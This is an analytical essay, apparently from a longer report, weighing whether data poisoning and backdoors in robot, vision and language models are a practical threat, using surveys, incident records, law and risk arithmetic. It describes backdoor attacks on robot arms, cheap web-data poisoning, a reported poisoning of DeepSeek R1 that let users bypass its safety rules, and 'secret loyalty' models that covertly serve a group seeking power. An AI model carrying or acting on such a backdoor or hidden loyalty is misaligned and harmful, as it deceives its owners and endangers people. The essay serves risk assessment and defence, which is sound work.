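A robot's owner can reduce the harm from a backdoor without knowing that it exists. A separate controller can check each movement the policy proposes before the motors carry it out. The controller can cap the arm's speed, stop the arm when it meets more than a set force, and keep the hand out of certain areas, such as the space where a person stands. These limits apply whether a dangerous movement comes from a backdoor or an ordinary error.

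Limiting speed is particularly effective because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed:

E = ½ · M · v²

where M is the effective mass of the moving arm. At 1 metre per second, an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg carries 2.5 joules. At a quarter of that speed it carries about 0.16 joules, and it needs much less distance to stop. The disadvantage is that every ordinary task takes longer. A force limit has a similar cost, because a robot that can't push hard enough to hurt someone may not be able to open a stiff drawer either.

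Many of the published attacks would stay within such limits. A frozen arm doesn't exceed a speed limit, and an arm that drifts 2 mm per action moves almost normally. FlowHijack includes a loss term that keeps the arm at its usual speed. In these cases the limits may still prevent an injury, but they don't ensure that the robot completes its task.

Rules written for a specific task can cover more. DropVLA makes the gripper open while an object is in the air, so a controller could refuse to open the gripper unless it is close to a table or shelf. That would prevent the drop whatever the trigger was, but it would also stop the robot from handing a cup to someone. The controller has to run separately from the policy and the software around it, because an attacker with the access TrojanRobot assumes might otherwise be able to change the rules too.

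## What surveys, incident records and published practice show

Few companies will pay to train 250 models instead of one, or to build a separate controller for a robot arm, as protection against an attack they don't expect. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft asked 28 organisations what they expected.

### What 28 organisations feared

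Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten worked in cybersecurity, and the others ranged from healthcare and banking to food processing. At each one, the researchers interviewed the person in charge of building models and the person in charge of security. They asked which of 11 attacks would affect the organisation most.

Poisoning got 10 answers. Model stealing, in which an outsider copies a model by sending it queries, got 6. Backdoored models were a separate item and got 4, so poisoning in the broad sense may account for as many as 14. (The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.)

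Schwarzschild and colleagues cite this survey as finding that companies are "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning, but the sample is too small to support that claim. Of the 28 organisations, 10 named poisoning and 6 named model stealing. If companies feared the two equally, 16 answers would still split at least that unevenly about 45% of the time. Even if the sample had been random, 10 answers out of 28 would be consistent with a true share for poisoning of anywhere from about 21% to 54%. But the survey left out start-ups, and 22 of the organisations worked in fields where security matters more than usual.

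The question was also about harm, so a company could believe that poisoning would hurt it more than any other attack and still consider it very unlikely. The organisations' plans suggest that many did. Only 6 of the 28 were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning, and one security analyst, who was more worried about phishing and malware, said the subject "looks futuristic". Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 weren't securing their machine-learning systems at all.

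Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned abusive in 2016 after users sent it abusive messages. A financial company mentioned Tay when explaining its choice. The ranking may therefore partly reflect one famous incident, which involved the interviewers' own employer.

The survey is even weaker evidence about cameras and robots. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world as the top threat, and the researchers think this may be because none of the organisations had products such as cars or drones.

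### How often practitioners report an attack

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, used an anonymous questionnaire to ask 139 practitioners about their experience of attacks as well as their fear of them. About 6% of the practitioners worked in computer vision.

The researchers first asked about security challenges without naming any attack. Poisoning came up 7 times in the answers, evasion (altering the input to a finished model) 3 times and model stealing once. Ordinary security problems such as access control came up 35 times. The researchers then described several attacks and asked how relevant each was. Poisoning caused the most concern, as it had in 2020. Evidently, few practitioners think of poisoning unprompted, but they take it seriously when someone describes it.

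The questionnaire also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. A high rating can therefore reflect little more than an alarming description.

Twenty-four participants, or 17.3%, said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but their descriptions make the figure look much less dramatic. Nine gave no usable detail, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Three described evasion, but two of these cases involved autonomous vehicles whose image recognition had made errors, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

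That leaves two reports of poisoning. One mentions only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, employees of a partner company hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. If the account is accurate, it is a real case of the dishonest labelling that companies risk when they hire outsiders. The sabotage was much cruder than anything in the research literature, as it needed no trigger or surrogate model, and somebody noticed it.

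Two reports among 139 people is 1.4%. In a random sample, that would be consistent with a true share of about 0.4% to 5%, but the real uncertainty is larger. People who have dealt with an attack may be more likely to answer the questionnaire, which would raise the figure. A successful backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact, so its victims may not know about it, which would lower the figure. Some participants also had trouble telling an attack from an accident. One described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a very common family of malware had distorted a retrained model, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

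Participants who thought poisoning was irrelevant to them most often said, 14 times in all, that no outsider could reach their training data. Eight doubted that anyone would have a motive, and five relied on people who checked the data. One participant's company collected its data in its own clinical studies. These reasons are sensible, but whether the first one holds depends on where the data originally came from.

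### Does a security background make people worry?

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals. They recruited the participants through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni. For each kind of background, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as strong a link between background and concern if the two were unrelated. Researchers conventionally call a link significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

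Kakkad and colleagues conclude that concern is associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions about a security background, and 0.101 and 0.056 for the two about machine learning.

The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 is far too small to support that contrast. Ten of the 12 participants had worked in machine learning, so any comparison by work experience depends on the answers of the other two. The researchers also ran six such tests, and even if background made no difference, six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. With a standard correction for this, neither of the security results would be significant, though one of the two privacy results would.

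The larger survey of 2022 makes the pattern more believable. The 40 respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning considered the real attacks more relevant than the others did, and their organisations had more protective measures. General knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference to concern about poisoning. Grosse and colleagues note that knowledge may cause worry, or worried people may learn about the subject. If the pattern is real, the developers who choose the training data may worry less about poisoning than security staff who never see the data.

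A sample of 12 or 28 can show that a concern exists and what reasons people give for it, but not how common the concern is, let alone how common the attacks are.

### How much training data can outsiders reach?

In the most useful survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) questioned 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. About half worked at companies with models already in use, and 9.2% worked for car makers or their suppliers. The researchers asked whether a third party could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs, rather than how much respondents feared attacks. They then compared the answers with the access assumed in published attacks.

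Of the participants, 71.6% said outsiders could not reach their training data, and 6.6% said the data was publicly accessible. The rest gave some other answer or none. To use a backdoor, an attacker must also give the finished model an input containing the trigger. Only 4.7% of participants, about 13 people, said outsiders could reach both the training data and the inputs.

These figures could be too high, because access to data doesn't always include the ability to change it. For example, a company that publishes its finished dataset lets anyone read the files, but doesn't let them alter the copy it trains on.

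There are better reasons to think they are too low. Grosse and colleagues looked separately at the participants who had said their training data was inaccessible. Of these, 47.1% used no data from public sources, but about 42% used some. One in ten took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Even if nobody can break into such a company's servers and change its files, someone who buys an expired domain could change a picture before the company downloads it. A participant in the earlier survey said, "No one can access the training samples", which may be true of the finished dataset but not of its sources.

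Downloaded models can also carry backdoors. Of the participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used no outside models. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a popular model doesn't need access to these companies' data. The 4.7% figure has a further weakness for robots, because the survey asked whether outsiders could submit inputs to the model, which most people would take to mean sending queries. A person who puts a mug on a table in front of a robot's camera also supplies an input, but the robot's owner may not think of it that way.

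Grosse and colleagues then compared the participants' data with the attacks that Cinà and colleagues had surveyed. In this comparison, "poisoning" means general degradation, and "backdoor" also covers attacks on chosen inputs without a trigger.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this share | Backdoor papers that alter this share | Participants with this share from public sources |
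|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30% | 3 | – | At most 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | At most 10.7% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | – | – | 30.3% |

The participants' figures don't add up to 100% because the questionnaire's answer options didn't match the ranges in the papers and the researchers had to estimate the first two. The single paper in the third row is not among the 16 poisoning papers in the survey by Cinà and colleagues. In 13 of those 16, the researchers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. Companies tended to take either a lot of their data from public sources or none, so the range researchers studied most was the least common in practice.

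Even this comparison overstates what an attacker could do, because it treats all public data as data that one person could change. In the five image datasets for which Carlini and colleagues priced expired domains, $1,000 would buy control of between 0.01% and 0.32% of the images. Even a company that took all its images from the web would be safe from an outsider who had to alter 10% of them. The survey is therefore strong evidence that most older attacks meant to degrade a model's overall performance have little practical value.

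The evidence against poisoning as a practical threat is much weaker for attacks that need little data. Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.01% of training pairs, and someone who buys domains could do the same. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge several papers that alter less than 3% of the data and call for more such work. Robot data is a different case, because the average contributor to the first LeRobot community collection supplied 1.8% of the episodes. A developer who trains on such a collection is in the small minority whose training data outsiders can write to.

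The survey's margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if the sample were random, but Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and most of the companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America. Participants could report only the access they knew about. More than half worked with fewer than about 1,000 values per example, which is too few for even a small colour photograph, so the percentages for companies that train vision models could be quite different.

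Participants who knew more about AI security were no more likely to restrict access to their data or models. Companies with more AI experience tended to take less data from public sources, but the correlation was weak (−0.24). Grosse and colleagues conclude that security isn't the main factor in these choices, and that preventing incidents will require regulation.

### What counts as a recorded case

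Many reported cases of poisoning involve chatbots that repeated a falsehood someone had planted on the web. The falsehood may have been in the training data and changed the model's parameters, or the chatbot may have found the false page in a web search while answering and summarised it. The second case is retrieval, which does not change the model. The chatbot should stop repeating the claim once the page is gone and the search index has been updated, whereas a poisoned model could repeat it without web access.

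To prove that false examples affected a model, an investigator would need to know that the examples were in its training set and, ideally, have a second model trained without them. Experimenters have both, but outsiders who study a commercial product usually have neither.

Tay comes closest to meeting this standard. According to Kakkad and colleagues, the bot learned from its Twitter conversations and began posting harmful messages within 24 hours because it had retrained itself on those users sent. If so, members of the public deliberately changed a deployed model through its training data. In their short account, Kakkad and colleagues don't distinguish messages that resulted from retraining from any in which Tay repeated what a user had just written. Tay was also an unusually easy target because it learned from strangers in real time, whereas an attacker who poisons a picture on the web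 may wait years for a developer to train on it.

Spam filters also learn from material that hostile strangers send. Stern, Nelson and their colleagues showed in experiments that attackers can poison a filter this way, but not that spammers have done so. A participant in the 2022 survey described real users who tried different comments to see which ones set off a spam filter, then shared the results. This was evasion rather than poisoning, because they were trying to get past a filter that was already trained.

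In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) concludes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". The memorandum presents four prominent real-world cases, including Tay. Two of the others demonstrate a weakness but are not recorded attacks. One is the work on Wikipedia and LAION by Carlini and colleagues, who never attacked the public version of either, and the other is a 2018 study of models related to the drug warfarin.

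The fourth case does involve a real adversary, the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. Hershkovitz describes how it places manipulated material in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may collect it for training or chatbots may find it when they search. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found popular chatbots citing websites associated with the network. A chatbot that cites a page has usually retrieved it. The network's material has therefore reached users through retrieval, but this evidence doesn't establish that the material changed any model's training.

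### Protest and false pages

Some recent cases described as poisoning are plainly retrieval. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Schneier quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Developers don't normally collect a page, train a large model on it and release the result within a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching.

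The same is true of a case in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). A Reddit group devoted to poisoning, founded in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. AdNews reports that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, after such groups had spread the story. Because a search summary is built from search results, the incident shows how easily a false page can reach readers, but it gives no reason to think that any model learned the story.

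Futurism reported in January 2026 that the Poison Fountain project tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect data designed to damage the models trained on it. A single source quoted by *The Register* said the project's members work for major American AI companies. If so, they may know something about how those companies filter their data. Nobody has shown how much of the material ended up in a training set or whether it had any effect, so for now Poison Fountain counts as an attempt. The same is true of artists who publish pictures treated with Nightshade, because the tool works in experiments but these don't establish its effect on commercial models.

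TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that data-poisoning campaigns will struggle against large companies, which filter and review their data. It argues that models used by hospitals, banks and government agencies are more exposed, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. The article offers no measurements, but its point about narrow datasets is plausible and applies to robots too.

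None of these incidents involves a robot or a camera. The closest are the sabotaged labels, which may have been for images, and the two vehicle errors, which were probably accidental.

### Why there are so few records

Recorded attacks may be few because attacks are rare or because victims seldom notice them, and the surveys give some support to both explanations. Grosse and colleagues suggest that incidents may be rare partly because so few companies give outsiders access to their data. But Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that security engineers mostly couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems. They described these systems as "illegible" to security analysts, who received no usable logs from them.

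Record-keeping for machine learning was also far behind that for ordinary software. A flaw found in a web browser gets a severity score and an identification number in a public database, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. Kumar and colleagues wanted an equivalent for machine learning, along with a searchable collection of known attacks. They suggested extending the framework that MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains for conventional hacking.

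MITRE now maintains such a collection, called ATLAS. According to *Data poisoning*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, ATLAS links poisoning techniques to named countermeasures. This helps developers know what to defend against, but it doesn't show how often attacks occur, because a technique can have an entry no matter how many people have used it.

Vectra AI also says that none of the surveys or analysts' reports it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning happens. The company sells security products, so it would have a strong incentive to quote one. The two reports among 139 practitioners are the closest these surveys come to such a figure, but they are far too few to base a rate on.

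Loose definitions make the records harder to use. As evidence that the threat of data poisoning is no longer theoretical, Vectra AI mentions that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the most popular trending model repository on Hugging Face. Malware attacks the computer that opens the file, whereas poisoning changes what a model learns, so counting this incident as poisoning would overstate how often anyone corrupts training data. It is still a serious warning for robot developers who download models from the same site, because it shows that attackers already use model repositories, and backdoored models would spread in the same way.

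### Official guidance and law

Governments have begun to treat poisoning as a risk organisations should plan for, even without a record of attacks. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and several partner agencies issued guidance on AI data security in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, it advises federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and private companies to verify where data comes from when they collect it and to carry out quality controls. The voluntary taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology gives developers and officials a common vocabulary for attacks and countermeasures.

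The advice on provenance would help against swapped files and make an attacker's other contributions easier to trace. Quality control is less reliable, because developers can interpret it in ways that have little to do with security. For example, the cleaning of the LeRobot community collections was a form of quality control, but a carefully recorded poisoned episode would have passed it.

Hershkovitz recommends that agencies require provenance and integrity checks while developers are building datasets and models, not only at deployment. He also advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur and to plan how to work with AI systems they can't fully trust.

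Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers the accuracy and security of high-risk AI systems, names data poisoning among the attacks that providers must address. It requires measures against them "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider this qualification crucial, because companies give outsiders such different levels of access that not every attack applies to every system. A factory that records all its own demonstrations and trains its own policy from scratch is much less exposed to poisoning by outsiders than a developer who trains on community uploads.

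But the same wording leaves much to the provider's judgement. Practitioners who dismissed poisoning in the 2022 survey mostly did so because they believed outsiders couldn't reach their data, yet in the 2023 survey about 42% of those who gave that answer were getting some of their data from public sources. A provider could make the same mistake in good faith and decide that no measures are appropriate. An assessment under Article 15 would therefore have to trace the data to the websites, contributors and contractors it came from, and cover any pretrained model the provider started with.

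## The dispute over whether poisoning is a practical threat

A provider that does nothing to guard against poisoning may be careless, or may have judged correctly that nobody will attack. Researchers disagree about how often each is true. They also misunderstand one another, because "taking the threat seriously" can mean publishing research on poisoning, expressing concern about it, paying for defences, or collecting data differently.

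### Papers, worries, budgets and data collection

Researchers have published many papers on attacks against machine learning and related defences. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, counted 88 among 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. But researchers who study poisoning do not necessarily expect attacks. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, recommend poisoning as a research tool. For example, a researcher can corrupt one step in a worked example and see how a language model's answer changes, which indicates how much the model relies on that step.

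Practitioners express concern when a survey describes poisoning to them, but in 2020 only 6 of 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning. Data collection has also changed unevenly. Six of the ten image datasets with expired domains now come with hashes for detecting altered images, but each user has to turn the check on. For language models, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that leading companies probably audit their finished models but don't yet keep a tamper-proof record of all their training data.

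The papers can therefore be good evidence that experts take poisoning seriously, even if the budgets show that companies don't.

### Probability times cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need to harden their models. They measure a company's risk as

risk exposure = probability of an attack × cost of the attack.

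They compare an ordinary model with a robust one, meaning a model that an attacker can't reliably manipulate. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that come from an attacker. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all mistakes cost the same and the extra training is free, the robust model is better only when

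z < A · p.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers supply 1% of inputs, a robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate to be worth using. By the same calculation, the 50-model vote that lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 93% to 70% would be worth using only if attackers supplied at least about a quarter of all inputs.

The result is very different if some mistakes cost more than others. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved in error, which an honest customer may repay but a fraudster will move abroad. If a mistake caused by an attacker costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, their equation would justify giving up as much as 48 percentage points of accuracy to stop attacks on 1% of inputs.

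The equation also fits evasion better than poisoning. Someone who evades a finished model has to alter each input, so it makes sense to count the share of inputs that come from attackers. A poisoner acts before training, and every copy of the model then has the effect. The damage depends on what happens when an input carries the trigger, even if very few do.

### Why they rate poisoning so low

Raff and colleagues nevertheless use the framework to rate poisoning for the average company. They put the probability of an attack near zero and the cost high, which makes the exposure near zero. They call poisoning "unrealistic" when the attacker has little or partial knowledge of the victim's system, and "impractical" when the attacker knows everything. By contrast, they rate evasion by an attacker with limited knowledge as realistic. They say they inferred these probabilities from each scenario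 and their own judgement.

The researchers who rated the threat near zero cite, among other evidence, a study by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues to show that poisoning is often ineffective. But that study was about people trying to protect their own photographs from face recognition, which is much harder than what an ordinary attacker has to do, so it gives little support to such a low rating.

Sceptics also call the threat "unrealistic" because ordinary data management, such as signing each example with its label and keeping older versions, can stop many attacks. This is a good argument against expensive robust models, but the sceptics still recommend these basic protections.

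Their most persuasive argument is that an attacker may have easier options. Someone who wants a hospital to record a false diagnosis could alter a medical image so that a model misreads it, but changing the patient's record would be simpler. They argue that an attacker who has to modify a lot of training data could probably use the effort better elsewhere. This argument is weaker against the several attacks in the literature that modify very little. Among the robot attacks, it applies most clearly to State Backdoor, where the maintenance technician could loosen a bolt instead.

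### A search that left out the crude cases

Raff and colleagues also looked for real attacks. They started from the case studies in MITRE's ATLAS collection, dropped those without a second detailed source, and added some well-known research presented as practical. Of the eight cases they kept, they classed none as poisoning by an attacker with little or partial knowledge. They classed two as poisoning with full knowledge, but neither fits the usual definition. In one, a printed patch on a hat fools a face recognition system that has already been trained. In the other, a face recognition company left its data and code open to outsiders, but they report only that an attack was possible.

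The search therefore found no poisoning, but it also excluded attacks that people carried out without machine learning, including the one on Tay. That exclusion makes sense for a study of automated attacks, but it is a serious weakness in a search for poisoning, which often needs no computation. The search would also have excluded the labellers who sabotaged their employer's training data, and someone who recorded three bad robot episodes by hand.

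Raff and colleagues name three groups that should worry more: governments and their suppliers, banks and similar institutions, and successful companies whose models other companies build on. The last group includes the developers of widely used robot policies. Nearly half the practitioners surveyed in 2023 fine-tuned models from third parties, which makes the "average company" harder to define. A small robotics firm may be an unlikely target itself but still receive a backdoor from a supplier that is a likely one. Raff and colleagues also expect attacks on models to become cheaper relative to other attacks as companies improve their ordinary security.

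### An invented fleet of robots

The value of defending against poisoning depends heavily on the probability of an attack. For example, a company might run warehouse robots on a policy trained partly on outside recordings. If an attacker poisoned the policy and triggered the backdoor, the company would lose $4 million in damaged goods, stopped work and retraining. Checking contributors, verifying signatures and running extra tests would cost $40,000 a year and prevent half of such attacks.

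| Yearly chance of a successful attack | Expected loss without checks | Expected loss the checks prevent | Worth $40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $400 | $200 | No |
| 1% | $40,000 | $20,000 | No |
| 5% | $200,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

The checks pay for themselves if the chance of an attack is above 2% a year. That threshold falls to 0.2% if the robots work beside people and an attack could cost $40 million. It falls further if the company can get half the benefit of the checks for a tenth of the price.

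Nobody has the data to say whether the true figure for such a company is 0.01% or 5%, and the same arithmetic leads to the sceptics' conclusion at the first figure and the opposite conclusion at the second. The framework still helps a company see which estimate would change its decision.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues tried to base their estimate of the threat on attackers' behaviour. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used adversarial examples or computed gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 its detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that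 attackers had known for decades.

They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect. The organisers ranked teams by how few queries they sent to the detector. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own knowledge of phishing. A criminal short of time might have preferred the third-placed team's method, even though it ranked worse on query count, the usual measure of an attack's effort.

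Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers choose the cheapest way to reach their goal, and that researchers rarely measure what an attack costs. Only three of the papers they reviewed gave a price in dollars, and none included labour costs. The well-known $60 figure for buying expired domains also excludes the labour of choosing images and running the servers.

Their evidence comes mostly from evasion, and they don't claim to have settled the matter. They end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Other researchers still rely on the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intruders in computer networks, cites it to argue that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the most practical attacks.

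The argument counts against some poisoning attacks much more than others. Gradient matching requires a surrogate model and hours of computation to alter pictures that a labeller would probably never examine closely, whereas buying a domain, mislabelling images or recording a robot that stands still requires no gradients. If attackers prefer easy methods, the first poisoned robot dataset will probably resemble Bühler and Schutera's crude episodes more than the subtle drift in SilentDrift. Simple checks of the recordings would then be more useful than the sceptical position might suggest.

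### The case for concern

Researchers who consider poisoning practical point to how little money and effort it can take. Lapsed domains are cheap to buy, anyone can upload robot recordings, and 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes. The sceptics' objection about effort does not apply to an attack that needs so little data. The damage may also stay hidden, because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests.

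In a 2023 talk on the domain-buying study he wrote with colleagues, Nicholas Carlini accepted much of the criticism of his field. He said that about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning had produced "almost no 'real' attacks". He thought researchers had concentrated on how much harm an attack could do and neglected whether anyone could carry it out. For instance, the usual account of poisoning a web dataset required an attacker to go back in time, because the maintainers had already collected the pages. Buying expired domains solved that problem, and he concluded that poisoning web-scale datasets was a practical threat.

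Carlini's two statements are consistent because the first is about how often attacks have happened and the second is about whether one could work. He told people who had recently downloaded the affected datasets that they had trusted him not to poison them. They had, and nothing bad happened, so the example supports the claims that the attack was possible and that few people who could carry it out will do so.

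*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* combined similar views in 2022. It says that attackers already poison systems in practice, citing Tay and a group of extremists who tagged pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" so that Google's image search would show them. The second case was a deliberate attack with false labels, but the pictures may have reached users through the search index without changing a trained model. The article also criticises attacks that require control of the entire training set, and calls for research under more realistic conditions. It is pessimistic about defences, since few researchers had tested them against attackers who knew how they worked and nobody could say how much protection they offered.

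Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that attacks are "already happening in the wild". Their example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. They report that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, learned from this text and that users could then bypass its safety rules. If so, one person working alone poisoned a widely used model. But Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, and outsiders can't train a second DeepSeek R1 without the text to see whether it behaves differently. The case is therefore weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, though stronger than a chatbot repeating a web page.

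He and colleagues, who study language models, doubt that attackers often get poison into the training data. Developers filter web pages for quality and safety, and produce much of their later training data under supervision. Even if poison gets through, further training may weaken it, and an attacker who targets an early stage usually can't control or even predict the later ones. He and colleagues still want researchers to study poisoning, but with attacks that account for filtering and later training. They mention web crawling as a promising place to look.

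### Secret loyalties

Some AI safety researchers worry about a much larger harm from poisoned language models. They say a model has a "secret loyalty" if it works for a particular person or group while appearing to serve its owner. In the scenario that worries Forethought most, a company uses such a model to build its next models, the loyalty is passed on, and the models eventually help someone seize power.

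Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when AI does AI research as well as human experts. It argues for starting work earlier because defences take time to develop, experiments can help predict when the danger will begin, and companies may need years to build systems that record all their training data. Banerjee and Aarne similarly think that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker but may gain both soon.

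Some people who are worried about the threat also argue that attackers have easier options than poisoning. Forethought suspects that companies can't reliably stop someone from swapping a deployed model for another. If so, an insider could train a disloyal model on a private computer and substitute it without poisoning anyone's data.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Phantom Transfer* that filtering is less reliable than He and colleagues suggest. They told one language model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to write short answers to thousands of unrelated questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed favourable to it, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. When asked to name a favourite country or religion, these models often named the one the first model had been told to love. Models trained on clean answers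 almost never did.

The researchers tested 11 ways of cleaning the data, including a control that deleted a random tenth of it. None reliably removed the effect. One method gave another model a full explanation of the attack and had it judge the answers, and another rewrote every answer. Spectral Signatures, the filter that removes unusual groups of images, also failed. Questioning the finished models sometimes revealed the tampering, though less often when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

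In the main tests, every answer in the fine-tuning data was poisoned, which gave the attacker a large advantage. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the share of answers that were poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues had found instead that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share.

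The difference may depend on whether clean data counteracts the poisoning. Clean text doesn't counteract a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, but ordinary answers do counteract a general bias toward a country. If this explanation is right, a robot backdoor triggered by a strange word may need only a few poisoned episodes, however large the dataset is, while a permanent change in how the robot moves would require poisoning a fixed share of the dataset.

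Researchers do not yet know whether subtler goals need more poisoned data. Producing gibberish and naming a favourite country are both simple behaviours. A secretly loyal model would have to recognise opportunities, act on them and hide its purpose during tests, and neither experiment shows how much data that would take. Both experiments used language models, so they provide even less evidence about how much data it would take to teach a robot a subtle form of sabotage.

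### What missing incidents prove

Sceptics can fairly ask why, after two decades of research, the records contain so few attacks. How much this proves depends on how often victims notice. Suppose 1,000 companies run fleets like the invented one for a year. Let p be each company's chance of suffering a successful attack and d the chance that a victim recognises and reports it. If the attacks are independent, the chance of no reports at all is

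(1 − p · d)^1000.

The chance of a year without reports falls to 5% when p · d is about 0.3%. If every victim reports the attack, a year without reports is good evidence that p is below 0.3%, well under the 2% at which the checks pay for themselves. If only one victim in ten reports it, p could be as high as 3%, so a year without reports doesn't show whether the checks are worthwhile.

The lack of reported attacks still supports the sceptics to some extent. If one victim in ten reports an attack, the chance of a year without reports is 99% if p is 0.01%, and 37% if p is 1%. Someone who believed the higher figure should therefore be less confident in it after a year without reports. Poor detection weakens this evidence, but it doesn't make a lack of reports evidence that attacks are common.

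The calculation also treats the companies as separate targets, but they may not be. If each of the 1,000 fine-tunes one of three public policies, a single poisoned policy could affect hundreds of them at once. A year without incidents would then be closer to three observations than to 1,000, and would provide little evidence about the chance of a rare, widespread failure.

Detection also depends on what the attacker does. An owner would probably investigate a robot that injured someone, but dropping one box in a thousand looks like normal robot error. An untriggered backdoor causes no incident. The lack of recorded poisoning incidents is therefore fairly good evidence that poisoning hasn't caused many conspicuous disasters, but much weaker evidence against hidden backdoors or small losses.

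Deliberate poisoning tests could directly measure how well defenders detect attacks. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government arrange for private security companies to try to poison frontier models. Forethought describes a similar contest in which one team plants an attack and another looks for it, with each team improving its methods in turn. If defenders found nine out of ten planted backdoors, the lack of recorded attacks would be much more reassuring. Nobody appears to have run such a contest on a shared robot dataset, though the smaller models and datasets would make it cheaper.

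### Whether robots are different

When training data is scarce, a robot policy is easier to poison because one contributor can supply a noticeable share of the episodes, but the data can also be easier to check. He et al. make the same point about checking the small datasets that users collect to adapt language models. Bühler and Schutera's 320 clean episodes last 80 minutes, so one person could watch them in an afternoon. Nobody is likely to watch the 22,900 episodes used to train SmolVLA as carefully.

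Robots also need fewer stages of training than commercial language models, so there may be less later training to weaken the effect of poisoned data. If a developer fine-tunes a policy on community recordings and then deploys it, no further training can weaken a backdoor from those recordings. The doubts that He and colleagues raise apply more strongly to poison in the images used to train the underlying vision model.

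The risk of physical harm makes poisoning more serious, as in the invented fleet, but limits on a robot's speed and force can reduce that harm. A poisoned arm that moves slowly behind a fence and sometimes drops boxes may do its owner less damage than a poisoned spam filter would.

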